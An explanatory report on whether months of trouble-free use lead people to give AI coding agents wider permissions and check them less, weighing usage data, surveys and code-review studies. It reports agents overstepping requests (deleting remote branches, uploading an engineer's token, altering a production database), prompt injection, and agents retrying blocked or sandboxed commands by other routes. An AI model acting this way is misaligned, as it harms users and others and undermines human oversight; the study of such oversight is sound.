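# Does incident-free use of AI agents lead people to accept more risk?

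## What would it mean for users of AI agents to accept more risk?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, as well as producing text. One common kind is the coding agent, which writes and repairs software, often on the programmer's own computer. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agents in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code. People who use these agents for months without visible harm often give them wider permissions and check them less. That pattern alone does not establish that the lack of visible harm causes the change or justifies it, or that the change exposes people to more harm.

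Those quiet months are an incident-free record, meaning that the user noticed no harm while using the agent. Harm may still have occurred. If an agent copies a password to the wrong server, for example, the damage may surface a year later, or in a place where the user never looks.

### What a coding agent does in a session

The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on it in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this loop into gathering context, acting and verifying the result. If the request is "fix the failing tests", the agent may run the tests, read the error messages, find the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again to check the fix. A larger job can take dozens of actions. The agent can run any command that the user could type into the terminal, the text window programmers use to control their computers.

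Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit. These copies can't undo actions that affect remote systems, such as databases, outside services and live deployments.

Agents sometimes take harmful actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log: one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a production database, which holds live customer data. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but went further than the user had meant, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in a file or web page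 for the agent to read. Anthropic lists a fourth possible cause, a model pursuing a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

### Permission prompts and the ladder of settings

In a permission prompt, an agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows the command "npm test", which runs a JavaScript project's tests, and a short description of its purpose. The user can choose from four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no. The second and third answers also reduce the number of future prompts.

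Choosing "don't ask again" saves an allow-rule that applies to every later session in the same repository. Users can also write these rules themselves. A rule that allows every command starting with "git log" lets the agent read a project's history, but one shortened to "git" allows everything the version-control program can do, including commands that destroy work.

Allow-rules are one rung on a ladder. The table follows the settings in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, leaving out two special-purpose modes.

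| Setting | What goes ahead without the user's approval | What can still stop an action |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Reading | The user, at a prompt |
| Manual mode with allow-rules | Reading, and any command that matches a rule | The user, for everything else |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands within the project | The user, for other commands |
| Auto mode | Nearly everything | An automated classifier |
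| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | A few fixed safeguards |

"Auto-approve" is a general term for settings that let an agent act without the user approving each action. Claude Code's auto mode and bypass mode are both examples. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions that could do real damage and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. The agent can look for another way after a block, but approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Bypass mode turns off both the prompts and the classifier. A few protections remain, including a check before the agent deletes the user's home directory, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a setting that removes that check too. Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments. The first time someone uses it, Claude Code shows a warning and asks them to accept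 responsibility. Once they accept, later sessions skip the warning.

Other vendors offer a similar range of permission levels. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists manual permissions, assisted permissions (an AI model screens each action, and the user sees only those it does not approve) and "allow all". The settings in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* range from read-only browsing to full access without approvals, nicknamed "yolo".

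OpenAI's guide also distinguishes between when the agent must ask for permission and what it can technically do. A sandbox, which is a boundary that the operating system enforces around the commands an agent runs, sets the technical limits. It typically lets commands write only inside the project folder and limits their access to the internet. According to a University of Vermont help page, the agent's own software checks permission rules before an action starts, whereas the sandbox restricts what a command can do once it is running.

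Codex uses a sandbox by default. In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it covers only shell commands, not the agent's file-editing tools. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent may retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, and if the user has saved a rule allowing that command, the retry runs without a prompt. A rule that someone saved months ago to avoid an interruption can therefore also let a command run outside the sandbox.

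### Permissions, scrutiny and stakes

Users can change how much risk they accept in three ways, and only the first appears in the settings.

Users can accept more risk by letting an agent do more without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats this as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and which tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator could run all day unsupervised, while one with a browser, a terminal and many credentials could stop for approval at every step. So even when the model improves, somebody still has to grant the agent wider permissions.

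Users can change their level of scrutiny, meaning how closely they examine an action or its result before accepting it. Scrutiny can change independently of permissions. A programmer in manual mode who presses "yes" without reading has narrow permissions and almost no scrutiny, while another might let the agent edit freely and then read every changed line before using it. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, a guide for developers, warns that permission modes are no substitute for code review, since an agent can write code that runs and is still wrong.

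Users can also give an agent work where a mistake would do much more harm. A user may start with a throwaway script and, months later, give the same agent, under the same settings, a database that customers rely on. This third change is easy to miss in usage data because a log of approvals may not show what was at stake.

### Accepted risk as expected harm

Accepted risk is the expected harm that remains after the user has made these choices. Four factors determine it:

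expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × share of harmful actions that nobody stops × severity

Severity has to mean the average damage from the harmful actions that get past review. This could differ from the average over all harmful actions, because reviewers may catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones. The damage may also fall on someone other than the user. In another of Anthropic's logged cases, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster, and the agent picked the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else.

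Scrutiny affects the third factor. The choice of task mostly affects severity, and a sandbox mainly limits it. Wider permissions can raise several factors at once, because the agent takes more actions in a day, some of them are more dangerous, and a person reviews fewer of them.

The factors can work in opposite directions. For example, a programmer might use an agent for some months, then relax after the vendor releases a better model.

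| | At first | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per month | 200 | 2,000 | 10 times as many |
| Chance that an action is harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | one fifth |
| Share of harmful actions that nobody stops | 20% | 40% | doubled |
| Severity | $1,000 | $1,000 | none |
| Expected harm per month | $40 | $160 | 4 times as much |

The user is exposed to four times as much harm even though the agent has become five times safer per action. The total would have fallen if the number of unchecked actions had grown less than fivefold.

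Accepting more risk can be reasonable. Expected harm per action has dropped from 20 cents to 8, and the programmer may be getting ten times as much work done. If the additional work is worth more than the extra $120 a month in expected harm, the programmer is right to accept the risk. It is a mistake when users misjudge a factor, most likely the chance of harm or the share they would catch, and so accept a risk they would refuse if they knew the real numbers. Even in the later period, a harm gets through only about once in six months, so the programmer could badly misjudge the risk for months without finding out.

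Real values for these factors are scarce, and the published figures for the third, the share of harmful actions that nobody stops, come from Anthropic, which sells the product. In a test on 52 overeager actions from its employees' sessions, the company's classifier let 17% through. Employees had refused these actions or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a later experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. On those figures, the third factor would be about 0.86 with human review and 0.11 with auto mode.

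If that is roughly right, a typical user who switches from manual mode to auto mode gives the agent wider permissions but accepts less risk per action. However, paid testers may well check less carefully than developers protecting their own work, and Anthropic conceded when it introduced the classifier that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Switching to a more permissive mode is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a user has accepted more risk.

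### Rival explanations

Suppose that accepted risk does rise over months of use without an incident. Several explanations could account for it:

- Justified learning: the user has found out that the agent is reliable at these tasks, and has relaxed about as far as the evidence warrants.
- Underrating of rare events: a few quiet months usually contain no example of a rare disaster, so the disaster comes to feel less likely than it is.
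- Habituation: each prompt that ends harmlessly weakens the user's response to the next, whatever the user believes about the agent's safety.
- Risk compensation: a protective measure makes the activity feel safer, and the user responds by behaving more riskily.
- Drifting organisational norms: a team comes to treat departures from its safety rules as normal because nothing has gone wrong.
- Causes unrelated to the record: the models improve, the vendor changes a default, or a deadline leaves no time for checking.

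Justified learning and habituation can occur together, but they deserve different judgments. Justified learning produces calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. Habituation can leave users with bad habits in how they use the agent, even when their opinion of it is accurate.

The last item on the list deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because users' permissions can widen for reasons other than a clean record. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the starting setting on several of its plans, and newer versions of Claude Code start that way on every plan. Anyone who had never chosen a setting could go from approving individual actions to approving hardly any by installing an update. Vendors also advise users to widen permissions as they gain experience. Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, for example, recommends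 the default approvals as the starting point for someone still learning what the agent does. A user who follows that advice will grant wider permissions over time even if they never consider the agent's clean record. In its usage study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual growth of auto-approval as a sign of accumulating trust, but acknowledges that part of it may be users setting up the product the way they like it.

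Findings on risk compensation do not automatically apply to incident-free use of agents. That large literature, which includes work on car safety features and sports helmets, studies how people respond to a new protective measure. Such a measure changes the situation, as when a sandbox limits what a bad command can reach. A clean record leaves the agent and its surroundings as they were and only gives the user information, which is weak or strong depending on how long the record is and what the user would have noticed. Drivers might respond differently to an airbag than to ten years without a crash. With agents, the two causes often arrive together. A developer who turns on auto mode after half a year without trouble has both a new safeguard and a clean record, and a log of the switch will not show which of them mattered.

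## Do people give agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them?

On average they do, at least with Claude Code, the agent with the most public data. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which compared newer and more experienced users in interactive sessions, where a person types requests and can watch the agent work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approval of any action, in roughly 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

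Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts on a request until it stops by itself or the user interrupts it. Readers can cite the rise in auto-approval as evidence that experienced users supervise agents less, or the rise in interruptions as evidence that they supervise them more.

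In the February study, Anthropic also measured how long turns last, but by date and across all users. The 99.9th percentile (one turn in a thousand lasts longer) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. Turn length is a crude measure of trust because it can include time the agent spends waiting. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code logs by a company that sells software for managing engineering teams, describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

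### Settings in mid-2026

By June 2026 permissive settings were common. In its August post on auto mode, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are broad. Anthropic reported that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, but did not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A rule allowing Python in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs.

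Sixty-two percent of users had at some point used bypass mode or answered "don't ask again" to a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

Anthropic did not break these figures down by users' experience. The 49.5% and the 62% would also rise over time in almost any fixed group of users, whatever they thought of the agent, because an allow-rule stays in the settings until somebody deletes it, and anyone who has once clicked "don't ask again" counts from then on. The share of sessions that begin in bypass mode is more informative because it can fall as easily as rise, but Anthropic reported it for only one date.

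Some independent evidence suggests that developers are delegating more to agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They labelled a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months of data, which run to September. This is only a rough sign of wider permissions, since a programmer can approve every step by hand and still write none of the code. The sample also leans towards early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

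### The reasons users give

A log can show that someone turned on auto-approve, but only the user can say why. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then built a survey from what they had heard. It drew 115 respondents, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Three of the answers bear on experience:

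- 31.8% oversee the agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times.
- 33.6% have become less careful about permission requests over time.
- 57.0% are more likely to grant a permission when they trust the tool or its vendor, whether from experience or by reputation.

The first answer comes closest to the idea that a clean record makes people relax, but "performed reliably" can mean more than "nothing went wrong". A programmer who has read ten of the agent's changes and found them correct knows much more about its reliability than one who has merely noticed no trouble. The second answer gives no cause. The third mixes the user's own experience with the vendor's reputation, which a user can know about before the first session.

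Respondents pointed more often to the situation than to the agent's history. Most said they are more likely to grant a permission when the agent works in a controlled or isolated environment (82.2%) or when the access has clear bounds (81.3%). In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay more attention when the work is important or risky. Respondents could choose several answers, so these figures don't measure how much each factor contributes. They suggest that many users consider the consequences of an action when they decide, and don't simply relax with time.

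Interview participants gave agents more freedom for different reasons. One had worried about permissions at first, then saw that the requests were all alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another said that with a delivery due in three hours, they would ship the code without reading it if it worked. A third found that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool, and a fourth had grown more trusting as the tools matured. Only the first, and perhaps the fourth, gave the agent more freedom because of its record.

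Salerno and colleagues relied on self-reports, and they suspect that 33.6% is too low because people may not notice or admit that they have become careless. They also recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted users with strong opinions about permissions.

A smaller survey shows that people can want fewer prompts without being confident in the agent. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents before building an agent that adjusts how often it checks in. All but one had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Yet 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 about losing their own understanding of the code, and 10 about security vulnerabilities. Shukla and colleagues write that developers'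 preferences change as they build trust, encounter mistakes or move to tasks with different stakes. That is plausible, but a single survey can't show change over time.

### Does the clean record cause the rise?

Auto-approval rises with experience, as it would if months without trouble made people trust an agent, but several other explanations would also account for the increase.

One possible explanation is that the agent got better. Someone who signed up in October 2025 and was still using Claude Code in February 2026 had a better product, and perhaps good reason to let it do more. Anthropic argues that capability can't fully explain the growth in the longest turns, because that growth was smooth across several model releases, where one would expect jumps. But users need time to find out what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement in the model can change their behaviour slowly. Anthropic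 also improves the rest of the product daily, which could make the growth smoother.

Later data fit the smooth pattern less well. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes under Claude Opus 4.6, then rose above 150 minutes as customers began to use Opus 4.7. By late April they had settled near 90 minutes, within the older model's range. A release can evidently set off a largely temporary burst of long runs.

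The effects of better models and clean records are also hard to separate in principle. Users rarely learn that a model has improved by reading about its benchmarks. More often, they notice that the agent makes fewer visible mistakes. In that case, the cleaner record reflects a real improvement in the model, so relaxing oversight in response would be at least partly justified.

Claude Code's default settings offer a much duller explanation. At the time of the February study, Claude Code started every new user in a mode that asked for approval of each action. Someone who had always wanted fewer prompts needed a while to discover the other settings, and could move in only one direction. The gradual slope that Anthropic takes as a sign of growing trust is compatible with this, because an average can be gradual even when no individual is. If one user switches to auto-approve at session 30, another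 at session 200 and a third at session 600, each of them changes abruptly and the curve for the group still climbs gently. (Users who joined after the default changed in August 2026 start from a different place.)

Dropout could also contribute to the rise. The curve compares beginners with the people who kept using the agent, and those who disliked it or found the prompts tiresome may have left. As an extreme case, suppose nobody ever changes their habits, and of 1,000 new users, 200 always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 150 of the first group and 225 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share that auto-approves rises from 20% to 40%. For dropout alone to explain the rise, auto-approvers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as other users to reach 750 sessions.

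That is a large difference, but the people at the far end of the curve are unusual. Anthropic drew the curve from users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably started out with different preferences from everyone else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Dropout probably accounts for some of the rise, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much without individual users' histories.

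Experienced users may also use the agent more skilfully or give it bigger jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, using a model to rate how well each user understood the task. Each prompt led to about five actions by the agent in novice sessions and about twelve in expert sessions. The difference was smaller, but did not disappear, when comparing sessions with the same kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can rate as an expert in their first session, before the agent has built up any track record with them.

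The work also changed over the same period. Between October 2025 and April 2026, by Anthropic's estimate, the value of the average session rose by 27%, and the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Approving each step becomes less practical as a job gets longer. On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents, the February study found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Users who move on to larger tasks could therefore auto-approve more often without trusting agents more.

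Deadlines are a weaker explanation. The interviews clearly show that they make people careless, but they would produce a rising curve only if they became more frequent with experience. This could happen if people try an agent on hobby projects first and then take it to work. However, 30.8% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they are more careful at work than on personal projects, which would have the opposite effect.

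Prompt fatigue fits the curve better, because the number of prompts a user has seen grows with every session. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a job. This suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex, but it doesn't prove it, because most prompts are for harmless commands that users are right to approve, and a user can reject a plan just because it isn't what they had in mind. Fatigue can also set in too quickly to be the result of months of good experience. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts within a single session.

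A clean record still contributes to fatigue. If one approval in twenty had caused visible damage, people would keep reading the prompts, so the absence of harm lets them form a habit of approving without reading. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to mistake that habit for trust, since software that learns from past approvals may treat a tired user's clicks as considered preferences. Shukla and colleagues built such software, called Hedwig. Five approvals of changes to a file lower the threshold for later changes to it, and three denials raise it. Users can withdraw the autonomy they have given, but the system was tested on made-up approval histories and not in a user study, so it is unknown whether real developers' approvals carry the information Hedwig relies on.

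Incident-free use is probably one of several reasons people give agents more autonomy. About a third of the respondents in one survey describe something close to this reason, and the fatigue explanation depends on it indirectly. The rise from 20% to 40% doesn't measure the effect of incident-free use, because better models, new settings, dropout and larger tasks could each have caused part of the rise.

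### Have experienced users switched from approving to monitoring?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users may supervise better, since approving hundreds of harmless commands wastes attention.

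There is evidence that people actively supervise agents rather than accept whatever they produce. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary. Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about equally often when the agent was writing all the code. Software also suits supervision because a programmer can test and compare the result before releasing it.

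But the interruption rate can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Less often, users interrupted because they had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the "corrections" may have been responses to dangerous actions, but most interruptions on this list are ways of steering the work. Anthropic also found that people interrupt more on complex tasks, and acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder ones.

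Turn length also complicates the comparison, because experienced users' turns may contain more actions and so offer more occasions to interrupt. Nobody has published the number of actions per turn by experience, but the figures for subject expertise give an idea of how much it could matter. If a beginner's turn has 5 actions and an experienced user's has 12, interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn work out to 1 and 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions, a fall of a quarter. After Anthropic's statistical controls, however, experts' turns were only about 40% longer than novices'. If the same difference held between experienced users and beginners, interruptions per action would rise by more than a quarter. The published rates therefore don't show whether experienced users interrupt more or less often per action.

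It is also unclear whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Both curves are averages over everyone with a given number of sessions, so one group could be letting the agent run unwatched while another watches it closely. The survey found both groups, with 40.2% of respondents letting the agent run with little active monitoring. Jellyfish Research found that in 83% of the longest turns (the top 0.1%), a person was active for at most 30% of the time, but this measure does not count someone who watches without typing as active.

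The independent data also doesn't show interruptions rising with delegation. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and this rate held steady over months in which vibe coding more than doubled. The comparison with Anthropic's data is imperfect, because Baumann and colleagues tracked a changing population over time, while Anthropic compared users by experience. The logs may also be missing sessions that users gave up on entirely, because the tool publishes a session only when some of the work goes into the project. Still, if people were replacing approvals with closer watching on a large scale, interruptions would probably have increased somewhat.

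A permission prompt lets the user stop an action before it starts, while a user who only monitors the agent can't interrupt an action until it has started. This matters little for a long edit, because the user can stop the agent halfway and undo the changes. But a command that deletes a remote database or sends an email may finish before even an attentive user has read it. Such actions seem to be rare, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions on its public API were irreversible. At the 2,000 actions a month in the earlier example, that would still be 16 a month, and monitoring protects the user from those only if something else stops the agent first.

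### What data would separate these explanations?

Anthropic's curves combine different people at different stages of experience. Following the same people from their first session would resolve much of the uncertainty, because their records would differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | What individual records should show |
|---|---|
| Clean record | Among similar users with the same model and tasks, those whose agents happened to make fewer visible errors widen permissions sooner |
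| Better models | New and experienced users both widen permissions after a release |
| Cautious default | Most users switch once, early on, however the agent has performed |
| Dropout | Users who reach 750 sessions were already auto-approving at a high rate in their first 50 |
| Harder tasks | The rise shrinks or disappears among tasks of similar length and difficulty |
| Prompt fatigue | Users switch after long runs of prompts, even when the agent has recently made mistakes |

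The first comparison is the most important and the hardest to make. Chance plays some part in whether an agent makes a bad mistake in a given month, so two similar users can end up with different records, almost as if a researcher had assigned them at random. But careful users notice more errors than careless ones. If researchers counted only the errors that users complained about, careless users would appear to have the cleanest records, and clean records would seem to cause carelessness when the carelessness had come first. So researchers would need an automated check that finds errors independently of the user.

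Interruption rates can't test the monitoring explanation, because they leave out the times when a user should have interrupted and didn't. To measure those misses, researchers could plant harmless but clearly wrong actions in ordinary sessions, with the users' consent, and record who intervenes and how quickly. Anthropic's reading would be right if experienced users on auto-approve stopped as many of these actions as users who approve each step, and stopped them before they finished.

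## Do experienced users check less, and do they miss more?

People seem to check an agent's work less closely as they see more of it, both at permission prompts and in code review. It is much less clear that experienced users miss more. Measuring this requires knowing how many dangerous actions or faulty changes there were to catch. The experiments that had this count covered a single session, and the study that followed people for months did not have it.

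### A dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, published in August 2026, measured scrutiny directly. The testers worked on a coding study in a purpose-built environment, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

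Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked about the same share throughout.

On those figures, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell by more than two thirds, from 17% to 5%. But because they already missed 83% at the start, the rise to 95% would increase expected harm by only about 15%. Most of the failure came before a long run of harmless prompts could have caused it. Testers may have learned to approve prompts without checking them from years of clicking through warnings in other software, but the experiment can't show that.

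The setting probably affected the results in both directions. Approving a strange command in someone else's test environment may not be careless, but people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual.

The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly assigned when that command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already got through 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic published the experiment in the post that announced auto mode as the default, and a low score for human review supports that decision. The decline also happened within one session, so it can't show how months of use affect someone who rests between sessions.

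Some testers may have read the command without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traces 31 of them partly to approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, but testers may not have recognized the danger. Obscure commands could help explain why testers caught so few from the start, but not the decline, since a command is no harder to understand after 50 prompts than after five.

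### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

The best record of the same people checking agents' work over time comes from code review. An agent working on a shared project can propose its changes in a pull request, which a person reviews before the project accepts them. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The reviews came from public projects and covered about seven months of 2025.

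Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by the reviewer's experience and split them into ten groups. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the least experienced group and 42.4% in the most experienced, and the share of reviews that asked for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. When each person's earlier reviews are compared with their later ones, approval rises less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. This second comparison follows the same people, so dropout can't explain the rise, though it might explain the rise in auto-approval among Claude Code users.

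Reviewers also wrote fewer inline comments (remarks attached to a particular line of code). The average fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first step to 0.79 in the last. Still, more than half of the reviews in the last step ended without an approval.

Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written code from the same projects. Its approval rate fell while the rate for agents' code rose, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. In January 2025 they approved 37.8% of human-written pull requests and 30.7% of agents'. By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the agents' rate had risen to 41.7%. These monthly averages don't track individual reviewers, and the work may have changed too. If developers began giving agents the easy jobs and keeping the hard ones, the agents' rate would rise and the human rate would fall without any reviewer changing their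 standards. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but a small change can be harder to review than a large one.

Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that agents' code deserves more trust. They may have been overloaded and approved more to get through the queue. Or they may have stopped looking closely after many good experiences.

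Yu and colleagues favour habituation combined with a growing workload as the explanation. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly, whereas the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to have the largest drop in comments. But well-founded trust could produce the same pattern. Someone with good reason to think an agent reliable also has good reason to spend less time inspecting its code. And because inline comments often point out problems, code with fewer problems will get fewer comments and more approvals, however carefully people read it.

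The evidence for overload is that the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes the time a request spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The slower reviews also weren't noticeably more likely to end in approval.

Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing whether the agents' code got better, which Yu and colleagues didn't measure directly. Their indirect evidence comes from people who reviewed more than one agent, whose approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, roughly nine to ten percentage points each. An improvement in just one agent couldn't explain this, but all the main agents received updates in 2025 and may all have improved. If they did, the reviewers may have been right to approve more. Tracing later bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them would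 show whether more faults were getting through.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Code review happens after an agent has done the work. A developer who reads every changed line may still have approved the agent's commands without looking at them, and some harmful effects, such as sending a password to an outside server, never appear in the code.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, about half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. Across the seven types of action in the survey, the share of respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet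 and connected tools.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy make up for it by examining the remaining prompts more closely or by adding safeguards such as restricted access. They compared the autonomy respondents granted in 11 kinds of work with their approval habits for the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, those who granted more autonomy approved without close review more often. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguard use showed a reliable link.

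People who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what an agent has changed, were also more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that this one habit carried over because a diff gives people something concrete to check.

People may also adjust their care to the stakes less than they say. Most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said that they pay more attention when work is important or risky. Yet the 65 people in Wu and colleagues' survey who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. They may have had better sandboxes, or so many prompts that they couldn't read them all, but the survey can't show whether either explanation is right.

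Wu and colleagues' survey doesn't show that anyone became less careful, because it asked people only once to describe their own habits. Approving a familiar, harmless action at a glance is also often sensible. The evidence that people become less careful at approval prompts still comes mainly from Anthropic's single sessions and from the third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents who said they had become less careful.

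### Checking that misses the fault

Users can also spend time checking and still miss what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, then ran a laboratory study in which 36 other people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a silent defect, which those tests did not detect, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the tests did not prove the code correct.

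Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain most of these misses. But they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects through other kinds of checking.

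In one task, for example, the agent had to write code that totals a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether experienced users miss more, but with 36 participants it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect in either direction. Experienced users might also know better where agents go wrong but look less carefully, and these two effects could cancel out.

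Weak evidence suggests that a run of success reduces checking. One interviewee checked an AI system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the laboratory, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task separated the failure from the defect. The gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. However, the second group had only six people, so a few of them could have produced much of the gap.

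### How a repeated warning loses its effect

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), explain that people form a mental model of a warning the first time they see it. When a similar warning appears, they automatically and unconsciously compare it with the model. If it matches, they rely on the model and look at the warning and think about it less. Each repetition makes the model more stable. The model fades somewhat during a break from the warnings, and a change in a warning's appearance disrupts the match, so attention returns.

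Habituation to warnings can begin almost at once. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans in which activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. Permission prompts seem well suited to producing habituation because their layout and possible answers hardly vary. A prompt for a dangerous command looks almost the same as the fifty harmless ones before it.

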